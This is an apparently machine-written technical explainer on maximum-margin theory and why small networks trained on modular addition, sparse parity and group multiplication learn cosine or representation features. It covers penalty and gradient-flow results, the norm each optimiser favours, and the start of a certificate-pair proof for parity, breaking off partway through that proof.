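# Maximum-margin theory and the features neural networks learn on modular addition, parity and group tasks

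## The tasks, the networks and the margin

Maximum-margin theory describes which solution a neural network's training tends towards when many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The margin of a classifier is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the score of the best wrong answer. According to the theory, common training methods lead towards weights with the largest margin possible for their overall size. Since 2023 researchers have used this idea to explain why small networks trained on arithmetic, which start with random weights, often end with weights that form clean cosine waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the structure of the weights from the margin alone for modular addition, sparse parity and the multiplication of group elements. Each task has a finite list of inputs with one exact answer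 each, so a mathematician can work out the best weights on paper and compare them with those of a trained network.

### Three tasks

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the theorems, starts with a 12-hour clock, on which five hours after nine is two because 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output $(a+b) \bmod p$. With $p=5$, the answer for the pair (3, 4) is 2. There are $p^2$ possible pairs, 25 in this case, so the addition table is the complete dataset. A network can be trained on the full table or on a partial table, with the remaining pairs held out for testing.

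In sparse parity, each input is a row of $n$ signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the signs at $k$ hidden positions. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, call the set of these positions $S$ and draw it at random. For example, if $n=5$ and $S$ consists of positions 2 and 4, the input (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1) has the label (−1)(+1) = −1, whatever the other three signs are. The task is difficult because the product over any wrong set of positions, even one that differs from $S$ in a single position, agrees with the label exactly half the time over random inputs.

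A group is a set of elements with an associative multiplication, an identity element and an inverse for every element. For example, the rearrangements of three objects form a group of six elements, called $S_3$. Let $a$ swap the objects in first and second place, and let $b$ swap those in second and third place. Starting from XYZ, doing $a$ and then $b$ gives YZX, while doing $b$ and then $a$ gives ZXY, so the order matters. In the group task, the network receives two elements and has to output their product. Modular addition is a special case. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* that addition mod 113 is multiplication in the cyclic group of 113 elements, the rotations of a regular 113-sided polygon.

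### The network

The theorems concern a network with one hidden layer, which most papers call a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. It has no biases, which are constants added to a neuron's input. Each input number is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at that number's position, counting from 0, and 0 elsewhere. For $p=5$, the number 3 becomes $(0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$, and the dot product of a list of weights $u$ with this vector is $u_3$.

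A neuron has three lists of $p$ weights: $u$ for the first input, $v$ for the second and $w$ for the output. On the pair $(a,b)$ its contribution is

$$(u_a + v_b)^2\, w .$$

The neuron adds the weights $u_a$ and $v_b$ for its two inputs, squares the sum and multiplies the list $w$ by the result. The network sums the outputs of its $m$ neurons to get $p$ scores, one per possible answer, and predicts the answer with the highest score. Expanding the square gives $u_a^2 + v_b^2 + 2u_av_b$. The first two terms depend on one input each, so only the product $2u_av_b$ combines $a$ with $b$.

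Neurons for group tasks have the same form, with one weight per group element in each list. For parity, Morwani and colleagues use neurons $(u\cdot x)^k\, w$, where $u \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the $n$ signs and $w$ holds two scores, one for the label +1 and one for −1.

Practitioners usually use ReLU rather than squaring. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Squaring keeps the algebra tractable, and Gromov (2023) showed in *Grokking modular arithmetic* that a quadratic network of this form can learn modular addition by ordinary gradient descent.

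### Cross-entropy, weight decay and the size of the weights

Training needs a number to reduce, and for tasks with a fixed list of answers that number is usually the cross-entropy. For an example with correct answer $y$ and scores $f_c$ it is

$$\log \sum_c e^{f_c} - f_y .$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The network's scores are converted to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose that $p=5$, the correct answer scores 2 and the other four score 0. The prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.43. Doubling all the scores leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers the cross-entropy to 0.07 (own calculation). More generally, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) note in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a network that classifies every training pair correctly can still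 have any cross-entropy between 0 and $\log p$, the loss of a uniform guess. Training therefore continues to change the weights after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training pairs.

Without a limit on the weights, larger scores would always lower the loss. Weight decay limits this growth in the scores by shrinking the weights. In the update rule of Barak and colleagues, each step first multiplies all weights by a factor slightly below 1 and then subtracts a multiple of the gradient. The theorems instead add a closely related penalty, $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^r$, to the average cross-entropy, where $\theta$ is all the weights together, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is their size, and $\lambda$ and $r$ are positive constants.

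A network is homogeneous of degree $\nu$ if multiplying all its weights by any $s > 0$ multiplies its output by $s^\nu$. The quadratic network has degree 3, because the squared sum grows by a factor of $s^2$ and the output weights by a factor of $s$. The parity network with activation $x^k$ has degree $k+1$, and a two-layer ReLU network without biases has degree 2. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that only the direction of a homogeneous network's weights matters for its predictions, since scaling the weights multiplies all the scores by the same factor.

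### The margin and the normalised margin

The margin on a single example is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers. The network's margin is the smallest of these margins over the data. For example, if 24 of the 25 pairs for $p=5$ have a margin of 3 and the last has a margin of 0.1, the network's margin is 0.1.

Doubling all the weights of a quadratic network would raise a margin of 0.1 to 0.8 without changing any of its answers. To compare networks fairly, we use the normalised margin, which is the margin divided by $\lVert\theta\rVert^\nu$, where $\nu = 3$ for this network. This equals the margin the network would have if its weights were rescaled to norm 1. If the network had norm 2 before doubling, its normalised margin would be 0.1/8 = 0.0125 before and 0.8/64 = 0.0125 after. A maximum-margin solution is a setting of the weights with norm 1 and the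 largest possible margin.

Which setting that is depends on the norm, the measure of size. The ordinary L2 norm squares all the weights, adds them up and takes the root. Morwani and colleagues work with a family of norms written $L_{2,b}$:

$$\lVert\theta\rVert_{2,b} = \Big(\sum_i \lVert\omega_i\rVert^{\,b}\Big)^{1/b},$$

where $\lVert\omega_i\rVert$ is the ordinary length of all the weights belonging to neuron $i$. With $b=2$ this is the L2 norm again. Two neurons of lengths 3 and 4 have an $L_{2,2}$ norm of 5 and an $L_{2,3}$ norm of about 4.5. The theorems use a matched norm, one whose exponent $b$ equals the network's degree: $L_{2,3}$ for the quadratic network. Everyday weight decay corresponds to L2, which matches a two-layer ReLU network but not a quadratic one.

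### Reading a frequency off five weights

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of $p$ numbers as a sum of waves. For a list $f$ with entries $f(0),\dots,f(p-1)$ it is

$$\hat f(j) = \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} f(k)\, e^{-2\pi i jk/p},$$

and the size of $\hat f(j)$ measures how much of wave $j$ the list contains. Take $p=5$ and the list $\cos(2\pi k/5)$, whose entries are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. For $j=1$ the imaginary parts cancel and the sum is that of the squared entries, 2.5. For $j=2$ one multiplies the entries by 1, −0.809, 0.309, 0.309 and −0.809 instead, and the sum is $1 - 4\times 0.25 = 0$.

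For $p=5$, waves 1 and 4 have the same cosine at whole-number positions, as do waves 2 and 3, so for lists of real numbers each pair counts as one frequency. That leaves a constant part and $(p-1)/2$ frequencies, which is two for $p=5$ and 35 for $p=71$. Each frequency has an amplitude and a phase, which is a shift along the circle. For each list, the table gives each part's share of the total power, the sum of the $|\hat f(j)|^2$ (own calculation).

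| Weights at positions 0 to 4 | Constant | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1, −0.809, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The first two lists have one frequency each. The second contains the same five values as the first in a different order, so a list with a single frequency can look jumbled. The one-hot list in the last row has a flat spectrum, meaning $|\hat f(j)|$ is 1 for every $j$, and moving the 1 changes only the phases. A single-frequency neuron is one whose lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ are all cosines of the same frequency.

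The Fourier transform has to match the operation, though. Earlier work on modular multiplication reported weights that used every frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), those weights look dense only because the transform applied was the one for addition, and the same kind of weights are sparse under the transform for multiplication.

### The puzzle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the addition table mod 113 and analyzed how it computed its answers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, January 2023). The network turned its inputs $a$ and $b$ into cosines and sines at five main frequencies, and most of its hidden neurons used only one of them. Its score for each candidate answer $c$ was close to a weighted sum of terms $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113)$, where $k$ is one of the five frequencies. Such a sum accounted for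 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved the network's performance.

Cosines solve the task because they give the correct answer the highest score. With $p=5$ and the pair (3, 4), the correct answer is 2. The cosine of frequency 1 gives it a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 a score of 0.309, and the other two answers, 0 and 4, a score of −0.809. Adding the cosine of frequency 2 raises the correct score to 2 and brings all four wrong scores to −0.5 (own calculation).

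In the same month, Gromov wrote down explicit cosine weights for the quadratic network and found that training produces approximately the same ones. His main experiments used squared error without weight decay, so cosine features also appear outside the conditions of the maximum-margin theorems. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed the pattern in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, where they trained a ReLU network of 512 neurons on the full table mod 23. Every neuron ended with one frequency, and all 11 frequencies were present. Transformers use far fewer frequencies than two-layer networks do, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

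For groups, the counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation. A representation assigns a square matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying elements, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. For addition mod $p$, the number $k$ can stand for a rotation by $2\pi k/p$, whose matrix consists of cosines and sines, and each frequency gives one such representation. In February 2023, Chughtai and colleagues reported that the input and output weights of a network trained on $S_5$, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, consisted almost entirely of two irreducible representations and filled only 17 of 120 possible dimensions. Later researchers have disputed how such networks use these features to compute the product.

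Fitting the data does not require weights concentrated on a few frequencies. Morwani and colleagues show this with a network that memorises the table. For each entry $(a,b)$ with answer $r$, it has two neurons. In the first, $u$ is the one-hot list for $a$, $v$ the one-hot list for $b$, and $w$ the one-hot list for $r$ divided by 4. The second is identical except that $v$ and $w$ change sign. On the input $(a,b)$, the pair contributes $(1+1)^2/4 - (1-1)^2/4 = 1$ to the score of $r$. If only one of the inputs matches, the contribution is $1/4 - 1/4 = 0$, and if neither matches it is also 0. The network thus gives every correct answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer 0, using $2p^2$ neurons. All its weight lists are one-hot up to sign and scale, so their spectrum is flat. The same construction works for any group, and even for a table filled in at random.

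Different weights can also fit parity data. With two hidden bits, $(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2 = 4x_1x_2$ and $(2x_1+x_2)^2-(2x_1-x_2)^2 = 8x_1x_2$ both give the right sign, but the second expression weights the two bits unequally (own calculation).

The memorising network has a smaller margin than the cosine network. One can shift weight between the input and output sides of each memorising neuron without changing its output, and at the best balance the network's normalised $L_{2,3}$ margin is $2/(3\sqrt{3}\,p^2)$, or 0.015 for $p=5$. The largest possible margin for $p=5$ is 0.030, twice as large, and Morwani and colleagues prove that only single-frequency neurons reach the maximum. For $p=71$ the maximum is about six times the memorising network's margin (own calculation). However, the memorising network needs 10,082 neurons at $p=71$, and Morwani and colleagues trained networks of 500, so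 those networks could not have learned this particular solution. The example shows that accuracy alone does not force a network to use cosines, but it does not establish that the trained networks had an equally easy way to memorise.

In June 2025, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) still called a precise explanation of how Fourier features emerge an open problem, and listed the margin among several candidates. For sufficiently wide networks, and under a further condition on the group, Morwani and colleagues prove that every maximum-margin solution under the matched norm has the observed form: one frequency per neuron for addition, weights of equal size on the hidden bits and zero elsewhere for parity, and one irreducible representation per neuron for groups. The theorems describe an end point but not when the structure forms, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan observe of the result for addition.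 Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a real network comes close to these weights in a finite training run, with ordinary weight decay and only part of the data.

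## From cross-entropy training to a maximum margin

Networks learn modular addition by lowering cross-entropy, while the theorems about cosine weights concern networks with the largest normalised margin. Two groups of results connect cross-entropy training to the largest margin. The penalty result describes the global minimum of cross-entropy plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. It leads to the largest margin under whichever norm the penalty uses, but only if training finds that global minimum. The gradient-flow results follow the weights during training without a penalty. They don't need a global minimum, but the weights may not reach the largest margin, and the optimiser determines the norm.

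### A penalty that shrinks to zero

In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) analysed the objective that Morwani and colleagues later used, average cross-entropy plus $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^r$. They proved that as $\lambda$ shrinks to 0, the normalised margin $\gamma_\lambda$ of a global minimiser $\theta_\lambda$ tends to $\gamma^*$, the largest possible normalised margin. This holds for any norm, any positive $r$ and any homogeneous network whose scores vary continuously with the weights, provided that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. With the $L_{2,3}$ norm in the penalty, the limit is the largest $L_{2,3}$ margin, the quantity in the theorem on addition.

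The proof compares two networks of equal norm. On $N$ examples with $K$ possible answers, a network of degree $\nu$ with norm $M$ and normalised margin $\gamma$ scores every wrong answer at least $M^\nu\gamma$ below the correct one, so its average cross-entropy is at most $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-M^\nu\gamma})$. On the worst example, some wrong answer scores exactly $M^\nu\gamma$ below the correct one, so the average is at least $\frac1N\log(1+e^{-M^\nu\gamma})$.

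Now let $M$ be the norm of $\theta_\lambda$ and scale a maximum-margin solution up to the same norm. The two networks pay the same penalty, and $\theta_\lambda$ has the lowest possible total, so its cross-entropy cannot exceed that of the maximum-margin network:

$$\tfrac1N\log\!\big(1+e^{-M^\nu\gamma_\lambda}\big) \;\le\; \log\!\big(1+(K-1)e^{-M^\nu\gamma^*}\big).$$

For large $M$ the exponentials are small and $\log(1+x)$ is close to $x$. Taking logarithms gives, approximately,

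$$\gamma_\lambda \;\ge\; \gamma^* - \frac{\log\big(N(K-1)\big)}{M^\nu}.$$

The number of examples and answers enters only through a logarithm, and the shortfall vanishes as $M$ grows. $M$ must grow as $\lambda$ shrinks. If the norm stayed below a fixed limit, the cross-entropy would stay above a positive constant. But if a maximum-margin solution is scaled to norm $\lambda^{-1/(r+1)}$, both the cross-entropy and the penalty go to zero as $\lambda$ shrinks, so bounded weights cannot be optimal for small $\lambda$.

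### Penalties of a finite size

The theorem describes a limit, and for a fixed $\lambda$ the minimiser can have a smaller margin than the best network. Suppose there are two examples with two possible labels, and the weights can point in one of two directions. At norm 1, direction A gives both examples a margin of 1, while direction B gives them margins of 0.9 and 5. Set $r=\nu$, so that scaling the weights multiplies the margins and the penalty by the same factor. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the lowest total of loss and penalty is 0.056 in direction A and 0.053 in direction B. The minimiser therefore points in direction B despite its smaller margin, because the second example contributes almost nothing to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ the totals are 0.00102 and 0.00105, so the minimiser points in direction A. The minimiser switches direction at a $\lambda$ of about 0.0009 (own calculation).

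The choice between cosines and memorisation on the full table mod 5 is less delicate. Both the memorising network and the cosine network with two equally strong frequencies treat all 25 pairs alike and give the four wrong answers equal outputs. If $s$ is the cube of the $L_{2,3}$ norm, the cross-entropy is $\log(1+4e^{-s\gamma})$, so the cosine network, which has the larger $\gamma$, has the lower loss at every $s>0$. With a penalty of $0.001\,s$, the lowest total of cross-entropy and penalty is 0.19 for the cosine network and 0.33 for the memorising one. With a penalty of $\lambda s$, zero weights give a lower total than the memorising network once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.012, and a lower total than the cosine network above about 0.024 (own calculation).

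Wei and colleagues also give a guarantee for a small but positive $\lambda$ and for imperfect optimisation. Suppose that training reaches a total within a factor $\alpha \le 2$ of the minimum. In the case $r=\nu$, with

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{-1}\,\gamma^*}{\big(N(K-1)\big)^c}$$

for a large enough constant $c$, the normalised margin is at least $\gamma^*/(10\alpha)$. The proof takes $c$ to be at least 5. For $p=5$ there are 25 examples with 4 wrong answers each, so $\lambda$ would have to be about $10^{-12}$, and even a perfect minimiser would be certain to reach only a tenth of the largest margin. The memorising network has a larger margin than that, so this guarantee cannot rule it out (own calculation). The bound covers the worst case over all homogeneous networks and datasets, and a particular network can do much better. But for the penalties that people use in practice, it does not imply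 cosine weights.

### Gradient flow without a penalty

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so the weights move continuously in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. According to Lyu and Li, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-label version of cross-entropy) makes the weights of such a classifier grow forever, while their direction converges to the one with the largest L2 margin. For linear classifiers, the weights that minimise the loss with an L2 penalty also tend to this direction as the penalty shrinks to zero.

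Lyu and Li's analysis of homogeneous networks starts once the loss summed over all training examples drops below a threshold. For cross-entropy the threshold can be $\log 2$, which guarantees that every training example is classified correctly. Averaged over the $p^2$ examples in the full table, this threshold is 0.028 for $p=5$ and 0.00014 for $p=71$ (own calculation). The theorem does not cover earlier training, including the time at which a network leaves a memorising phase.

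They then track a smoothed version of the normalised margin. Write $q_n$ for the margin on example $n$. For the exponential loss $L=\sum_n e^{-q_n}$, which behaves like cross-entropy when the margins are large, the smoothed margin is

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/L)}{\lVert\theta\rVert^\nu}.$$

$\tilde\gamma$ lies below the true normalised margin by at most $\log N/\lVert\theta\rVert^\nu$, so the gap closes as the weights grow. Lyu and Li prove that $\tilde\gamma$ never falls after the threshold and rises whenever the direction of the weights changes.

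To see why, let $\rho$ be the L2 norm of the weights and split their velocity into two parts. One part, of size $g_r$, points along the weights and lengthens them. The other, of size $g_t$, is at right angles and turns them. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $g_r^2+g_t^2$. Because each $q_n$ is homogeneous of degree $\nu$, its gradient satisfies $\theta\cdot\nabla q_n = \nu q_n$, and this gives

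$$\rho\, g_r = \nu\sum_n e^{-q_n}q_n \;\ge\; \nu L\log(1/L).$$

The inequality holds because every $q_n$ is at least $\log(1/L)$. Since $\log\tilde\gamma = \log\log(1/L) - \nu\log\rho$, its rate of change is

$$\frac{g_r^2+g_t^2}{L\log(1/L)} - \frac{\nu g_r}{\rho} \;\ge\; \frac{\nu(g_r^2+g_t^2)}{\rho g_r} - \frac{\nu g_r}{\rho} \;=\; \frac{\nu g_t^2}{\rho g_r} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Any turning of the weights therefore raises the smoothed margin. The margin has an upper limit, though, so the turning must almost stop at some late moments. Lyu and Li show that the weights at these moments nearly satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the problem

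$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_n(\theta)\ge 1 \text{ for every } n .$$

Finding the smallest-norm weights with margin 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin at norm 1. At a KKT point, $\theta$ equals a sum of the gradients $\nabla q_n$ with non-negative coefficients, and only examples with the smallest margin have a positive coefficient. The combined gradient from these examples then points in the same direction as $\theta$, so training increases the norm of $\theta$ without changing its direction.

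This argument leaves open whether the direction converges. The direction could keep circling and approach several KKT points in turn, and Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function for which this happens. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) rules this out for networks with two possible labels by proving that the path of $\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ has finite length, so it converges to a single point. The proof requires the network to be definable, a condition that excludes functions that oscillate forever. Networks built from sums, products, squares and ReLU meet this condition. For networks with smooth enough gradients, including quadratic ones, the gradient also ends up parallel to the weights.

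### How slowly the margin grows

Lyu and Li derive exact orders of growth for both the loss and the weights. If $T$ is the training time, or for gradient descent the sum of all learning rates so far, then

$$L \sim \frac{1}{T(\log T)^{2-2/\nu}}, \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert_2 \sim (\log T)^{1/\nu},$$

up to constant factors. In a quadratic network $\nu=3$, so the norm grows like the cube root of a logarithm. Going from $T=10^3$ to $T=10^6$ makes the weights 1.26 times longer. The possible gap between the smoothed and the true margin shrinks like $1/\log T$, so halving it means squaring the training time (own calculation).

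In early experiments, the margin kept growing slowly after the network had fitted the data. In 2018 Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 200 synthetic examples for 20,000 steps. The training error reached zero within 50 steps, and a penalty with $\lambda=0.0005$ led to a larger margin than no penalty. In 2019 Lyu and Li trained image networks on MNIST handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs. The normalised margin ended near 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and reached about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The margin also grew in their networks with biases, although a network with biases in every layer is not homogeneous. In 2020 Ji and Telgarsky saw the margins converge in DenseNet, an image network with biases and connections that skip layers.

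*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has since given a proof for many such networks, those that deviate from homogeneity only by terms of lower degree. For example, adding a trainable constant to each score of a quadratic network adds a term of degree 1 to one of degree 3. Under the exponential loss with two labels, the smoothed margin again rises, the direction converges, and the limit is a KKT point for the network without its lower-degree terms. The added constants in the example therefore vanish from the limit. The rates for the loss and the norm are the same as before.

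The extension requires the loss to first fall below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network is from being homogeneous. The bound on the relative gap between the smoothed and the true margin shrinks only like $(\log T)^{-1/\nu}$. For degree 3, halving this bound means raising $T$ to the eighth power (own calculation). Under further technical conditions, the results also hold for gradient descent with arbitrarily large steps.

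### Where gradient flow can stop short

A KKT point need not have the largest margin. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro showed in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) that it need not even be a local optimum, so small changes to the weights could still increase the margin. For two-layer ReLU networks, they construct a dataset on which gradient flow from random starting weights ends at such a point with positive probability. In their example, one neuron grows without limit while another never changes, so the second neuron's share of the total norm shrinks to zero.

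In fully connected linear networks, gradient flow does reach the largest margin. In a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, the KKT point is a local optimum, though not necessarily the global one, if every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example.

The quadratic network on the table mod 5 has a similar problem (own calculation). Suppose it has 18 neurons. Nine use cosines of frequency 1, with the phases of $u$ and $v$ running through all combinations of zero, one third and two thirds of a turn, and the phase of $w$ equal to their sum. The other nine have zero weights. The score for answer $c$ is then proportional to $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/5)$, so the network answers every input correctly. The negative gradient of the cross-entropy is a positive multiple of the weights. Gradient flow therefore increases the norm of the weights forever without changing their direction,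 so that direction is a KKT point with a single frequency.

Using the nine idle neurons for frequency 2 at equal strength would raise the normalised L2 margin by 28% and the $L_{2,3}$ margin by 81%. Random starting weights contain every frequency, so training will not begin exactly at this point. Still, the example shows that convergence to a KKT point does not by itself imply that all frequencies appear.

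The norm is a separate obstacle, because gradient flow raises the L2 margin, whereas the theorem on addition uses $L_{2,3}$. Replacing one neuron of a quadratic network with two copies, each scaled by $2^{-1/3}\approx 0.79$, leaves the output unchanged. It also preserves the sum of the cubed neuron lengths, which determines the $L_{2,3}$ norm, but raises the sum of the squared lengths by 26% of the original neuron's share. Minimising the L2 norm thus favours concentrating the weights in fewer neurons, while minimising $L_{2,3}$ does not (own calculation). Even if gradient flow always found the global L2 maximum, the $L_{2,3}$ theorem would not determine what that maximum looks like.

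### Global guarantees for very wide networks

A matched norm makes the search for the largest margin much simpler. A neuron of length $\ell$ contributes $\ell^\nu$ times as much to the output as it would at length 1, and it adds $\ell^\nu$ to the matched norm. A network with matched norm 1 is therefore a weighted average of neurons of length 1. If the network can include every possible neuron, only the weights remain to be chosen, and every local maximum of the margin over those weights is a global maximum (own calculation). For two-layer ReLU networks with two labels, where the L2 norm is the matched one, Wei and colleagues note that one with one more hidden neuron than there are training examples can reach the largest margin of an infinitely wide network.

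Chizat and Bach used this setting in 2020 to prove a global result for training without a penalty. According to Gronich and Vardi's *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), the result shows that an infinitely wide two-layer network reaches the largest margin with respect to the variation norm, which measures the total amount of neurons needed to build a function. The network must be smooth as well as homogeneous, and Ji and Telgarsky point out that Chizat and Bach assume that the direction converges. Ji and Telgarsky prove a version for finite networks of degree 2, using an assumption borrowed from the infinite-width setting. A quadratic network has degree 3, so neither result gives the $L_{2,3}$ solution for addition.

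With a penalty, Wei and colleagues don't need to assume that training finds the global minimum, provided that the network is infinitely wide and of degree 2. They modify gradient descent so that each step replaces a tiny fraction of the neurons with random ones. This ensures that some neurons always point in a direction that lowers the loss, and training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum in a time that grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^4$. The proof also requires a neuron's output to be differentiable in its weights, which fails for ReLU at zero.

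### How the optimiser changes the norm

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method chooses the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, but the methods measure size differently. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient of the loss is (3, −4). The table gives the best step of size 1 under three norms (own calculation).

| Measure of the step | Method | Step |
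|---|---|---|
| L2, the ordinary length | gradient descent | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| $\ell_\infty$, the largest single change | sign gradient descent | (−1, 1) |
| $\ell_1$, the sum of the changes | coordinate descent | (0, 1) |

*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the results for gradient flow to the whole steepest-descent family. Once a homogeneous network fits its data, steepest descent with tiny steps raises the smoothed margin for its own norm, and every limit of the weight direction is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem for that norm. The proof uses the fact that the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the weights' speed, while the norm of the weights cannot grow faster than that speed. This avoids having to separate growth in the weights' norm from change in their direction. The argument requires the speed and the margin to be measured with the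 same norm.

The theorem also covers $L_{2,3}$. Steepest descent in that norm would move each neuron along its own gradient, by a distance proportional to the square root of the gradient's length (own calculation). The usual optimisers do not do this, and it would still lead only to a KKT point.

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. All weights then move by similar amounts, much as in sign gradient descent. A small stability constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. According to Gronich and Vardi, Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that Adam without momentum tends towards the maximum L2 margin, but only because the gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates the denominator and the method behaves like gradient descent. In practice the constant is usually negligible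 throughout training.

Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out and show that Adam tends towards KKT points for the $\ell_\infty$ margin, which measures a network's size by its largest absolute weight. Earlier work had shown this for linear classifiers. Gronich and Vardi extend it to smooth homogeneous networks with two labels, including those with quadratic activations but not ReLU. Their result assumes that the weights converge in direction to a limit with a positive margin. The learning rate must also shrink over time, and for a network of degree 3 it must shrink faster than $T^{-2/3}$ while its sum still goes to infinity.

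The change of norm matters for cosine features. If the L2 norm of five weights is limited, the weights with the largest dot product with the cosine of frequency 1 are proportional to the cosine itself. If each weight is instead limited to an absolute value of 1, the best weights are the signs of the cosine, (1, 1, −1, −1, 1). Their dot product with the cosine is 29% larger than the cosine's dot product with itself, but only 84% of their power is in frequency 1, with 12% in frequency 2 and 4% in the constant part (own calculation). This example does not determine the $\ell_\infty$ maximum-margin network for addition, because the remaining frequencies also affect the scores, but it is a reason not to expect pure cosines from the $\ell_\infty$ margin.

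AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, has a similar connection to $\ell_\infty$. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that the limits of AdamW are KKT points of the loss when no weight may exceed a fixed size. Its weight decay therefore acts like a limit on each weight rather than an L2 penalty on all of them, so the penalty theorem with the L2 norm does not describe it.

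Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It replaces the running average of the matrix's gradient with a matrix that has the same principal directions but equal strength in each. Gronich and Vardi prove that Muon tends towards KKT points for a norm that measures a network's size by the largest spectral norm among its weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The conditions on smoothness, convergence and the learning rate are nearly the same as for Adam.

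If a matrix has cosines in its rows and the phases are evenly spread, its spectral norm depends only on the strongest frequency. Adding an equally strong second frequency in further neurons leaves the spectral norm unchanged but increases the L2 norm by a factor of $\sqrt2$ (own calculation). Gronich and Vardi also found experimentally that the margin that training maximises depends on the optimiser.

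## Proving that a network has the largest margin: sparse parity

The results about training leave the separate mathematical problem of finding the weights with the largest margin and proving that no others do better. A direct search is difficult because the margin depends on the worst example, and which example is worst changes with the weights. Morwani and colleagues work with an average over the examples instead. Sparse parity is the simplest of their three tasks because it has only two possible answers.

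### An upper bound from an average

The smallest number in a list is never larger than the average of the list, even if some numbers count more than others. A network's margin is its smallest margin over the examples, so it is at most the network's average margin under any weighting $q$ of the examples. Let $g(\theta,x,y)$ be the margin on the input $x$ with label $y$. Then for every $q$

$$\gamma^*=\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le 1}\ \min_{(x,y)}\, g(\theta,x,y)\ \le\ \max_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[g(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

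This bound follows from the max-min inequality. The right-hand side is easier to compute because the weighting stays fixed while the network varies.

The bound is exact if a network $\theta^*$ and a weighting $q^*$ meet two conditions. Among all networks of norm 1, $\theta^*$ must have the largest average margin under $q^*$, and $q^*$ must give weight only to examples on which $\theta^*$ has its smallest margin. The average margin of $\theta^*$ under $q^*$ then equals its smallest margin, so $\theta^*$ reaches the upper bound and no network of norm 1 has a larger margin. Morwani and colleagues call $\theta^*$ and $q^*$ a certificate pair.

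The pair is easy to check but has to be guessed. Flipping the sign of any input bit leaves the parity task unchanged, except that it may swap the two labels. This symmetry suggests a $q^*$ that gives all $2^n$ inputs equal weight.

### Reducing the search to one neuron

Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the two output weights of a parity neuron $(u\cdot x)^k\,w$, for the labels +1 and −1. Only the difference between the two scores affects the margin, so we write $\beta=(w_+-w_-)/\sqrt2$. On an input $x$ with label $y$, the neuron adds

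$$\sqrt2\,\beta\,y\,(u\cdot x)^k$$

to the margin. Any part of $w$ that raises both scores equally uses up norm and changes nothing.

The network's margin on an example is the sum of these contributions, so its average margin is the sum of the neurons' average margins. The parity network has degree $k+1$, so a neuron of length $\ell$ contributes $\ell^{\,k+1}$ times as much as it would at length 1. If $\gamma$ is the largest average margin of any single neuron of length 1, a network with neurons of lengths $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_m$ has an average margin of at most

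$$\gamma\,\big(\ell_1^{\,k+1}+\dots+\ell_m^{\,k+1}\big).$$

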